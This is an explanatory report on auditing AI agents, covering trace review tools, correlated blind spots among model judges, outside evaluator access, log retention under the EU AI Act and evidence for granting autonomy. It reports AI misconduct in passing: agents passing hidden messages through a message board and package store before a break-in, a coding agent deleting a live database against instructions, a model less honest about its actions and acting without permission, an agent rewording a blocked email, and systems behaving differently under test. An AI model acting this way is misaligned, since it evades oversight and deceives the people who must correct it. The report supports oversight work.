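Sometimes a single run is too long to read. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who give agents research tasks lasting from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. Most reported spending an hour or more afterwards working out what the agent had done, and all of them had trouble recovering what it had decided and why.

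The tool they then built displays a run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, with the reasons and resulting files attached. A reader can start from a finding and trace it back to the choice that led to it. For instance, she might discover that an agent comparing six families of models had narrowed them to two early on, which would change how she read every later result.

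Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat display, both of which gave access to the full transcript. Participants reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the review much less demanding. These are self-ratings, and in the earlier study of web agents, people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A better test for auditors would be to plant a bad decision in each run and count how many reviewers find it.

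### Why more readers may not help much

If one model misses 40% of violations, adding other models helps only to the extent that they catch the violations it misses.

Suppose each of n readers misses a given fault with probability p, and the misses of any two readers have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one reader's miss is no guide to another's, and 1 means that they always miss together. The share of readers who miss the fault then has variance:

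(p(1 − p)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For m independent readers, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent readers that the panel is worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ghanem and Al-Bander take this formula from survey sampling, where ten people from one household give a pollster less information than ten strangers do. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5, no number of readers provides more information than two independent readers would.

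Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. Nine models would be worth exactly two votes at a correlation of about 0.44.

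The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. If the models had voted independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right in 91% of cases, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

Reading agent traces is a different task, and the correlation between judges may be higher or lower there. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges with publicly available weights were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.21. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. So using a variety of judges helps, but Kohli's panel shows that models from different companies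 can still make many of the same mistakes.

The formula describes averages, but an auditor may care more about faults that every reader misses, which Ghanem and Al-Bander treat as a shared blind spot. Suppose all readers in a panel miss the same 20% of violations, and each independently misses a quarter of the rest. One reader then misses 40% of violations, two together miss 25%, three miss about 21%, and adding more readers never brings the rate below 20%. The correlation between two such readers is 0.375, close to Kohli's figure. Adding readers can also increase false alarms if a flag from any one reader is enough. Two readers that each wrongly flag 10% of compliant runs will together flag between 10% and 19%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

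A second reader with different weaknesses could find some of the violations that the first one misses. A person might be the best choice, though people and models can struggle with the same difficult cases.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit, with a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure follows from values they assumed for their model, not from measurements of any audit. They assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent, and that the internal team reports what it finds with a probability of 0.6. The calculation is useful for seeing how much shared blind spots could matter.

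### Outside reviewers inside a company

So far, the auditor has been able to choose her own sample. But when outsiders have examined AI companies, the companies have often decided what they could see, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses how AI companies use their own models internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to the report, they gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had. The report recommends periodic assessments of this kind across the industry.

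On 14 October 2026, METR proposed terms for such work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Developers would let assessors interview staff privately and publish their findings promptly, and any redactions and limits on access would be public. The interviews could matter as much as the logs. An assessor who talked to the OpenAI team that noticed a message board in May could have learned of it without reading any transcripts.

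The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to get access similar to an employee's. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and its other partners have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

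With this kind of access, METR may be able to draw its own samples, including random samples of runs that no monitor flagged. But customer data is off limits, so those samples presumably can't include what Anthropic's models did for customers. If METR read 3,000 internal runs and found no fault, the bound of one in 1,000 would apply only to the runs it could have drawn.

At the speed assumed earlier, six people would need about six years to read the 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation, so they will probably leave most of the reading to models. If those are Anthropic's own models, they may share blind spots with the agents whose transcripts they read. A competitor's model might notice different things, but Anthropic would have to let confidential transcripts leave its systems. METR could avoid that by running an open-weight model on Anthropic's machines, though that model would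 probably be worse at reviewing the transcripts.

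## Which records should be kept, and for how long?

An outside evaluator with an employee's access can read only the transcripts that the company has kept. A company that deletes old records has to set the schedule before it knows which decisions people will dispute. Suppose the refund shop deletes every trace after six months, and in the eighth month a customer complains that the agent ignored her message about the neighbour who took in her parcel. The shop no longer has the message, so nobody can settle the complaint.

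The shop can delete a record later but can't recover a deleted one, which seems to favour keeping everything. For text logs, the cost of storage is a poor reason not to. If a refund trace takes up 200 kilobytes (an invented figure), six years of traces at 30,000 a month come to about 430 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But a browser agent that saved 100 screenshots of 500 kilobytes each in every run would fill about 108 terabytes over the same period.

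Privacy is a better reason to delete traces. They contain what customers wrote about their orders and sometimes about their lives, and anyone who breaks into the shop's systems can read the traces it has kept.

### What each method gives up

| Method | What an auditor can still establish | What she can no longer establish |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for a short time | Anything the log contains, until the period ends | Afterwards, not even that the decision took place |
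| Keep decision records for years | What the agent decided, on what material and under which rule, according to the record | Whether the record is true; anything it has no field for |
| Keep full detail around triggering events | How a flagged run unfolded | How often unflagged runs went wrong |
| Keep a hash and let the content go | Whether a copy that someone produces is the original | What the content was, if nobody produces a copy |

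Keeping every record for a short time works well if problems are discovered quickly, which the shop can check using its past complaints. Suppose 60 of its last 100 complaints arrived within 30 days of the decision and 95 within six months. With a 30-day limit, the shop would have deleted the trace before 40 of the complaints arrived, and with a six-month limit, before 5. The count should include complaints that the shop turned away because it had no records.

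A decision record that answers the ten questions can be short enough to keep for years. But once the trace is gone, nobody can check the record against it, so a false record looks the same as a true one. The record also covers only what its designer thought of, so it would probably not mention the staff remark "returns a lot, be firm".

The third method works like a car's crash recorder, which constantly overwrites its data until there is a crash. A crash is obvious at once, but a wrongful refusal may not come to light for months, and by then the shop may have overwritten the records of it. OpenAI staff first saw an agent using a message board more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a recorder triggered by the break-in would have needed to hold more than six weeks of data to include that first sign.

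As with the attachment to tx-23, a hash is useful only if someone still has the content. If the shop deletes the customer's message and keeps its hash, she may have the only copy. If the message would hurt her case, she can say she no longer has it, and the shop can't prove what she wrote. The copy must also match the original exactly, because one extra space changes the hash. Brömme therefore has software put each record into a standard form before hashing it.

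### Which events to record every time

A firm can reduce the risk of deleting the wrong records by listing in advance the events that it will always record in full. Brömme proposes a written capture policy with three classes:

| Class | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | A person's approval or rejection; privileged tool calls; access to outside systems; exceptions to policy; security decisions; changes to important files; messages about incidents; audit findings and what managers did about them |
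| Risk-based | Unusual messages between agents; conflicting recommendations; repeated failed tool calls; high-impact decisions; departures from the standard workflow; structured discussions before a decision |
| Nominated | Background discussion and reasons that may matter later |

A refund refusal isn't clearly on the mandatory list. It might count as a high-impact decision, but that is a matter of judgment, so two firms could adopt the same list and keep very different records. The shop should add refusals to the list explicitly. The risk-based class includes the kind of event OpenAI's responders saw in June, when agents were leaving each other messages in a package store.

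A component called the "historian" nominates records for the third class and labels events by relevance, so it has a lot of influence over which records are kept. Brömme's safeguard is to record each of its classifications separately, with the rule, the reason, the time and a signature. The firm can also sample the events the historian rated as unimportant. An auditor could use such a sample to estimate how much the historian misses, as she would with runs that a monitor didn't flag, but she would have to do it before the firm deleted the events.

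In Brömme's design, the smallest useful record contains an identifier, a type, the names of the people or agents involved, the policy and its version, the time, a reference to the previous record, a hash of the relevant file or message, relevance labels and signatures. In his example, such a record shows that an analyst made an approval decision about an agent's work under version 1.3 of a policy. The record contains only a hash of the document, so an auditor who wants to know what the analyst approved also needs the document itself. The design is conceptual, and Brömme has not tested whether its lists capture what auditors need.

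Some systems check permissions so often that a full record of every check would be impractical. Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, describes a gate that works out whether an agent may act at the moment it tries to. For a bank transfer, the gate needs the account's status, the transaction limit and a risk indicator. It has three possible results:

- *Execute*: all three are known and the transfer meets the rules.
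- *Deny*: all three are known and the transfer breaks a rule, for example by exceeding the limit.
- *Halt*: the gate can't tell. In the paper's example, the uncertainty of the risk indicator is 0.35 and the most the gate accepts is 0.2.

A full record of one attempt lists the facts the gate needed, why it needed them, how uncertain each one was, and the result. Fernandez allows a system to keep only a sample of these records if it logs every halt with its reason code, captures every change between executing and halting, and keeps a sample sufficient to reconstruct what authority the agent had at any given moment.

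Suppose an agent makes nine attempts, and the gate returns execute, execute, execute, halt, halt, execute, execute, deny, execute. The first two conditions require the system to keep the records of the fourth and fifth attempts, which are halts, and presumably those of the third and sixth, which come just before and after the halts. The system may drop the other five, including the denial. That seems to be a mistake, because in the earlier example of an agent that reworded an email after a policy check blocked it, the blocked attempt made the approved email suspicious. A firm that adopts these conditions should also log every denial.

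The third condition might keep the denial from being dropped, but it is so strict that it may allow few records to be dropped at all. In Fernandez's design, permission never carries over from one attempt to the next, because the facts may have changed. To reconstruct the second attempt from the first and third, an auditor must know that the account's status, the limit and the risk indicator stayed the same in between. If the system logs every change to these facts, she can check this, and the second record can safely be dropped. Otherwise, a sample without the second record doesn't meet the condition.

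### A schedule for the refund agent

The shop can combine the four methods by keeping different records for different periods. The periods below are invented. The shop chose six months because most complaints arrive by then, and six years because it assumes customers can sue for that long.

| Records | Kept for |
|---|---|
| Token and timing figures, server readings | 30 days |
| Full traces of all runs | 6 months |
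| Full traces of refusals | 2 years |
| Full traces of 300 runs a month, chosen at random, with names removed | 6 years |
| A short record of every decision: order number, dates, amount, result, any approval, and the versions of the policy, prompt and model | 6 years |
| Each version of the policy and the prompt | As long as any record refers to it |
| Everything connected with an open complaint, lawsuit or investigation | At least until it closes |

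With 27,000 refunds and 3,000 refusals a month, the shop would hold about 253,000 full traces at any time under this schedule. That is 88% fewer than the 2.16 million it would hold if it kept every trace for six years.

The customer who complained in the eighth month would now get an answer, because the shop refused her and still has the full trace. If the finance department suspects in the fourteenth month that someone split large refunds to avoid review, it can search the short records for two refunds on the same order, but it won't find the messages that might explain them.

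After three years, somebody might ask a harder question: did the agent refuse customers more often if staff had written a remark like "be firm" about them? It couldn't be answered from the short records alone, because they have no field for remarks. But the random sample includes 3,600 traces from each year, and if 2% of customers had such a remark, about 72 of each year's traces would contain one. That is enough to notice if the agent refused these customers three times as often as others, but not to detect a small difference.

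The shop should choose the random traces as soon as the runs end, so that nobody can influence the choice after a trace becomes embarrassing. It should also log each deletion and the rule that required it. An auditor who finds a gap, such as the missing hour of approvals for tx-31, can then tell a scheduled deletion from an unexplained loss, though she still won't know what the missing records contained.

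The policy and prompt versions are easy to overlook because they aren't part of any single trace. If the shop overwrites version 7 of its refund policy with version 8, thousands of records will refer to a document that no longer exists.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for "high-risk" AI systems. Four of its articles matter here:

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | For how long |
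|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system | Build it so that it logs events automatically | The lifetime of the system |
| 18 | Providers | Keep the system's documentation | 10 years after it goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control | At least 6 months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system | Keep the logs under their control | At least 6 months |

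*Article 12*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to recording events over the system's lifetime, but doesn't require anyone to keep each log that long. Article 19, on the same site, and the European Commission's *Article 26* require logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, so six months may be too short for, say, a refused loan. The ten-year period in Article 18 applies to documentation, as the software vendor Flux Point Studios explains, so an auditor in the ninth year may have a full description of how the system was supposed to work but no logs of what it did.

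Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to serve three purposes: identifying risks and major changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a provider could meet the three purposes with logs that can't settle an individual complaint.

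The EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require logs to be protected against tampering. An unsigned log can still have value as evidence, because an auditor can compare it with a gateway's records. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, by the developer of a log-signing tool, therefore goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed.

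These rules depend on what an agent does. An agent that scores credit applications, filters CVs or decides who gets healthcare benefits is in a high-risk category. The refund agent probably isn't in one, so the shop can set its own retention periods within the limits of other laws.

None of the four duties applies yet. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed these articles but did not otherwise change them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. A system on the market before its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

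Six months is also short compared with the time the amendment allows for fines. The AI Office, the EU body that will supervise some AI systems directly, can fine their operators up to five years after an infringement ends. It can order an operator to keep all the data the Office needs to assess compliance, but the operator may have lawfully deleted some logs before the order. For example, if the Office first becomes suspicious in the eighth month, the logs from the first month may be gone.

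Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. The relevant ones are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that refers to it. Once the EU has adopted a European standard for this purpose, regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that in June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was at the earlier enquiry stage. The project page *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, also lists the international standard as a final draft. In late November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

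The international draft gives little guidance on how long to keep logs. According to VDE's summary, an organisation needn't keep them indefinitely and should store long-term only those it needs for legal or regulatory purposes. Much of the content the draft lists concerns errors, such as error codes, retries and recovery steps. This is useful to a developer, but a wrongful refusal may produce no error. The refund trace would contain plenty of detail about the failed call in entry 7, which hardly matters, but the standard might not require the customer's message.

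### A short list and a long period

Rules for cars and for finance differ in how they determine which records to keep. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can stay in their lane without the driver steering, requires the car to record the time of a few kinds of event, including when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. The list can be short because investigators mainly need to know whether the driver or the system was in control. They can't use these records to find out what the cameras recorded or why the system braked.

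Financial regulators are less able to predict their questions, so they require firms to keep the content. Under MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services, firms must keep recordings of phone calls and electronic messages about client orders for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. The AI Act leaves such rules in place, and its Article 26 requires financial institutions to keep AI logs with the documents they must already keep under financial services law.

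The refund shop needs some of both kinds of record. A short list of events would show whether the agent refused a customer and whether anyone approved it. The dispute about the neighbour depends on what the customer wrote, which a list of events would not include.

### When a customer asks for deletion

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, limits how much personal data an organisation may collect and how long the organisation may keep it. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include data the organisation is legally obliged to keep or needs for legal claims.

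The AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure, in turn, doesn't apply where another law requires the data. A deployer can probably refuse to erase a log during the first six months, because the AI Act requires it to keep the log. After that, the deployer needs another reason. The refund shop needs one from the start. A possible lawsuit is a reasonable ground for keeping a refused customer's trace, but a much weaker one for keeping the traces of the 27,000 customers a month who got their money back.

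Sometimes the law requires an organisation to delete data but keep a record of what it did. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, police who use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect generally need authorisation within 48 hours. If a court or other authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data connected with the search, but they must still document the search in the police file. A later auditor can see that the search took place but can't check whether the match was right.

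The European Union's amendment creates a similar problem for tests of bias. An organisation may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in an AI system if no other data would work. It must record why it needed the data, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. After that, an auditor who doubts the result can't repeat the test, though she can still read why the data was needed.

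If the shop deletes a customer's message and keeps only its hash, it can still confirm a copy later, but the hash may still be personal data. Under the GDPR, data is personal if someone can link it to a person with the help of other information. A shop that stores the hash next to an order number can easily find out whose message it was. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that coded data may be personal for the organisation that can decode it but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The last hash of the day may therefore not be personal data for an outside timestamping service that receives nothing else.

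The shop can make a hash safer by adding a long random number to the message before hashing it. Without that number, nobody can find a short message or a date by trying every possibility. If the shop deletes the number along with the message, the hash reveals almost nothing about the customer, but it also stops being useful as evidence of what she wrote, because nobody can check a copy against it. If the shop gave her the number as a receipt before deleting it, she could still prove what she wrote, although the shop could not.

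Restricting access is another way to protect privacy, and it doesn't destroy any records. Shi and DiFranzo note that a full trace may expose sensitive data, while a summary may omit what someone needs to challenge a decision. They suggest giving each kind of reader a separate view, linked to the same source record by the same action identifier. The shop still has to keep the full source record, so restricting access doesn't help if the law requires deletion.

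Finally, the shop doesn't control every copy. Each model call sends the customer's message to the company that provides the model, which has its own deletion schedule. If the provider deletes its copies after 30 days, an auditor investigating a complaint made in the second month can't compare the shop's log with the provider's copy, which may be the only independent record of what the model received. If the provider will release copies, the shop could request those for its refusals before they are deleted, have someone independent compare them with the log, and keep the result. If the provider keeps its copies longer than the shop does, the customer's message may still exist after the shop has told her it is gone, unless the contract requires the provider to delete it too.

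## How much evidence should it take to grant a system more autonomy?

A shop that reviews its records will eventually want to use them to justify less checking. Suppose staff at the refund shop must still approve every refund above $500. They handle 2,000 of these a month and have rejected almost none lately, so the manager proposes letting the agent pay them without approval.

*Autonomy* here means the set of actions a system may take without prior approval. The refund agent may already refuse requests and pay small refunds on its own, but it needs approval for large ones. The manager can extend its autonomy one type of action at a time, and can withdraw one permission without shutting the agent down. An auditor can identify which records to look for when the question is specific, such as whether the agent may pay refunds of up to $1,000 without approval, but not when it is as vague as whether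 the agent is trustworthy.

### Which actions are suitable

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out five levels of autonomy for AI systems that write, defend and attack-test software:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person acts; the system may supply information |
| 1 | The system proposes; a person decides and acts |
| 2 | The system acts once a person has approved that particular action |
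| 3 | The system acts within limits that a person set in advance; a person can stop it, and audits a sample afterwards |
| 4 | The system acts; people learn of it afterwards or not at all |

The manager wants to move large refunds from level 2 to level 3. Ghanem gives five conditions under which more autonomy is justified:

- The action is reversible.
- A check independent of the system exists, and someone has measured its independence.
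- The system must act sooner than a competent person could review the action.
- There are so many actions that approval would become a formality.
- Delay helps an attacker.

The paper doesn't make clear whether an action has to meet all five conditions. One of its examples is fuzzing (feeding a program unusual inputs in an isolated environment to make it crash), which isn't too urgent for review. It seems more sensible to treat the first two conditions as reasons to think autonomy is safe, and the other three as reasons to think approval is costly or ineffective. An action that meets only the last three is a poor candidate for autonomy. Ghanem agrees in one such case, and doesn't let the system take an action that falls outside the preset limits even if it can't wait for approval.

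Ghanem considers reversibility the most important property. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to make changes. The company recovered because it could restore the data from a snapshot. The shop can't easily recover money from a customer, but it could hold each large refund for a day so that staff can cancel it. This helps only if someone notices the mistake within the day.

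To measure a check's independence, Ghanem compares how often it misses the agent's own faults with how often it misses faults planted by someone else. If a checker misses 10% of planted faults and 30% of the agent's own, the ratio is 3, and the checker's general record greatly overstates how well it checks this agent. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. However, a checker that misses 90% of both kinds also has a ratio of 1, so the shop needs the miss rate as well. A simple program that compares each refund with the price paid would probably do well on both measures. But it couldn't assess whether the refund policy itself was sensible, which Ghanem leaves to the person responsible for the policy.

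The urgency condition doesn't hold for refunds, because a customer can wait an hour. It holds for blocking a network attack, where waiting for approval is impractical, but that doesn't make the action safe. Ghanem's rule for assigning levels would allow level 3 for an urgent action that is either reversible or well checked, while the definition of level 3 mentions only reversible actions. The definition seems safer, since even a good check misses some faults.

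The remaining issue is the volume of approvals. At two minutes each, 2,000 requests a month take about 67 hours to review, which one person could manage. Staff have rejected almost none, either because the agent is nearly always right or because they have stopped checking. Ghanem suggests planting known faults to find out which.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test that compared users' review of permission requests with auto mode. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether Claude Code, the company's coding agent, may take an action. An outside firm had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

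Auto mode's classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. It follows that the classifier and the testers both caught 137, only the testers caught 6, and neither caught 110. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, rather than 6. Asking people to approve the commands that the classifier let through would therefore have added very little in this test.

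Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The block rate also doesn't show how often auto mode stops harmless commands. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

Ghanem predicts that at high volume, auditing a sample of a system's actions will catch more faults than approving every action, but the paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Taken literally, the prediction is doubtful. Approvers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would still stop 13.6% of dangerous actions, while a reviewer who checked a 1% sample without missing anything would find 1% of them, and only after they had happened. Sampling looks better if preset limits rule out the worst actions and if each fault the reviewer finds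 leads to a fix that prevents many more.

### What 300 clean decisions can justify

Suppose a larger retailer's agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, and reviewers read a random 300 and find no violations. By the 3/n rule for clean samples, the violation rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 violations a day (200 if the reviewers notice only half of the violations they read). The true rate may be far lower, but a sample of 300 is too small to show that.

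Whether 100 violations a day is acceptable depends on the harm each one does. Let N be the number of decisions a day, c the cost of one violation, L the largest daily loss the retailer will accept, and q the share of violations that reviewers notice. The highest acceptable violation rate is L/(Nc), so the number of clean decisions needed is:

n = 3Nc/(qL)

With 10,000 decisions and an acceptable loss of $1,000 a day, this gives:

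| Cost of one violation | Highest acceptable rate | Clean decisions needed | If reviewers notice half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 |
| $100 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 60 million |

If reviewers catch every violation, 300 clean decisions are enough when a violation means a $10 overpayment. If a violation means disclosing a customer's data at a cost of $10,000, reviewers would need to read 300,000 decisions, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

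By the same formula, the retailer also needs less evidence if it limits what the agent can do alone. If the agent acts alone on 100 decisions a day instead of 10,000, the retailer needs only a hundredth as many clean decisions for the same daily loss. Capping the size of each refund also reduces the evidence needed, because it lowers c. Tightening such limits often takes much less work than reviewing more records.

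The calculation treats one loss of $1,000,000 as equal to 100,000 losses of $10, although only the first might bankrupt the retailer. It also lets the retailer choose L, even though customers may bear part of the loss.

The manager could object that dropping staff approval should be compared with the present arrangement, not with perfection. If staff catch only 13.6% of violations, about 16% more will get through without their approval. That is a good argument against relying on weak approvals. But if that many violations would be unacceptable, the present number probably is too, and the shop should improve the check or tighten the limits.

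For rare and severe harm, the amount of evidence needed soon becomes impractical to collect. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, showed this for self-driving cars in 2016. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. If one person died, the company would need about 435 million miles.

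No company would leave its software unchanged for 12.5 years, and the miles logged before each update were driven by slightly different software. A clean record therefore can't be the main evidence that a system won't cause a rare disaster. Companies can also count less serious faults, stage dangerous situations in tests, or make the disaster technically impossible. The first two help only if those faults and staged situations resemble what would cause the real disaster, which is hard to confirm before one happens.

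### When old evidence stops counting

The retailer's 300 decisions came from one model with one set of instructions and tools, doing one kind of work. They become weaker evidence when any of these changes.

A newer model can behave worse than the one it replaces. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the new model was less honest with users about which actions it had taken and more often continued a task without asking permission. If a firm had let GPT-6 Astra work unsupervised because it reliably asked before doing anything unusual, extending that permission to the new model would have been a mistake, and the new model's own reports might have hidden the problem.

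New tools make new violations possible. If the shop lets its refund agent open web pages, the agent's earlier traces can't show how it responds to a malicious page. Similarly, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to revising its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Ghanem would have a firm remeasure a check's independence every time the model in either the system or its checker changes.

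Longer tasks can also expose new faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running work that staff had begun to use. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured, partly because a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole runs and then restored limited access.

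There is no accepted rule for how much weight to give old evidence after a system changes. A reasonable start is to run the new version on the 300 reviewed cases and have a person read only those where the decision changes. This takes little effort and can reveal that the new version is worse, but it can't show that the new version is safe on cases unlike the old ones.

Test evidence can also mislead because a system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Random sampling avoids this if reviewers draw the sample after the runs have ended, because nothing during a run then distinguishes the sampled ones. The shop's approval history doesn't have this protection. The agent may receive a message each time a person approves or rejects a refund, and may have learned to propose doubtful refunds because staff catch the bad ones, which they will no longer do once the shop drops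 approval. The manager should therefore look at everything the agent proposed, including what staff rejected or corrected, since the refunds actually paid reflect the staff's work as well as the agent's.

### The reduced-supervision paradox

Shi and DiFranzo use the term *reduced-supervision paradox* for a problem with granting autonomy. An agent is useful because its user doesn't have to watch each step. But the less she watches, the more she depends on the software that sets the agent's permissions, records its actions, stops it and repairs the damage. That software does the checking for her, and she may be unable to tell how well it works.

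Their evidence is the review of 63 public documents mentioned earlier, which covered 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and engineering notes. One person graded whether each document showed a given control clearly, partly or not at all, and nobody repeated the grading. Besides the gaps in stopping points and independent checks already described, the review found that only two documents clearly explained how to undo an action, and only one explained how an affected person could challenge it, while 40 clearly explained how the agent used its tools.

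Another 38 documents partly covered recovery, for example by mentioning snapshots without saying which effects they could reverse. A search for related words gave a similar result, with an average hit rate of 0.49 for terms about actions and traces and 0.11 for terms about stopping, checking, undoing and appealing. These findings don't test the paradox's claim that companies lose control as they supervise less, which remains an argument.

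Less supervision also means that staff review fewer decisions, which makes a rise in faults harder to notice. The study doesn't measure this problem. Suppose 0.5% of the shop's large refunds are faulty, and an update raises this to 2%. If staff review all 2,000 large refunds a month, the expected number of faults they see rises from 10 to 40, and attentive staff would notice. If they review only a random 150 after the system is granted more autonomy, the expected number rises from 0.75 to 3, which could easily be due to chance.

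### Granting in stages and withdrawing automatically

The shop can limit these problems by granting autonomy in stages. It might let the agent pay refunds of up to $600 alone, keep sampling, and raise the limit to $1,000 only if the results stay good. It can also decide in advance when to withdraw the permission, for instance if a month's sample of 150 contains three or more faults:

| | Chance of withdrawal in a month |
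|---|---|
| Fault rate still 0.5% | 4% |
| Fault rate up to 2% | 58% |
| Fault rate up to 2%, reviewers notice half | 19% |

If reviewers are attentive, the rule has a 92% chance of triggering within three months of the change, but the agent would pay about 40 faulty refunds in each month until then. If the shop withdrew the permission after two faults instead of three, the rule would have an 80% chance of triggering in the first month, but the shop would also withdraw the permission needlessly about one month in six.

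A rule set in advance helps because people find reasons to continue. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were exchanging messages through a package store and let the run continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains how the company has since changed its procedure for when staff are unsure. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arises. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

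People still have to decide on the withdrawal, but once they do, a system called Control Room can stop further model output in research work within 35 seconds, according to OpenAI. Nearly all the delay therefore comes from detecting and assessing the problem. At the retailer, an hour's delay would let through about 400 more decisions.

Withdrawing a permission doesn't undo what the agent has already done, so the method works better for frequent small faults than for a single disaster. It also requires someone to take over the work, and if the staff who approved refunds have moved to other jobs, the shop may have no one who can do it when the permission lapses. For this reason, Ghanem recommends scheduling regular practice without the system's help. Ghanem also recommends recording the name of the person who decided each extension of autonomy.

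### How users and companies decided in 2026

Users of coding agents seem to extend autonomy mainly as they get used to the agent. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models, many of them in Claude Code. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. According to jc-aiwiki, experienced users also interrupted the agent more, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They appear to have replaced advance approval with watching the agent and stepping in, which is close to level 3.

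Some of the increase may have little to do with evidence. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study's text, acknowledges that Claude Code originally asked for approval of every action and that some users may have changed the setting to suit themselves. People who distrust the agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that, among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December while success on the hardest tasks doubled. That is better evidence for giving the agent more freedom, but an agent can succeed at a task while exceeding its authority.

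Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. In August it made auto mode the default on several plans, giving models a level of autonomy that users previously had to choose.

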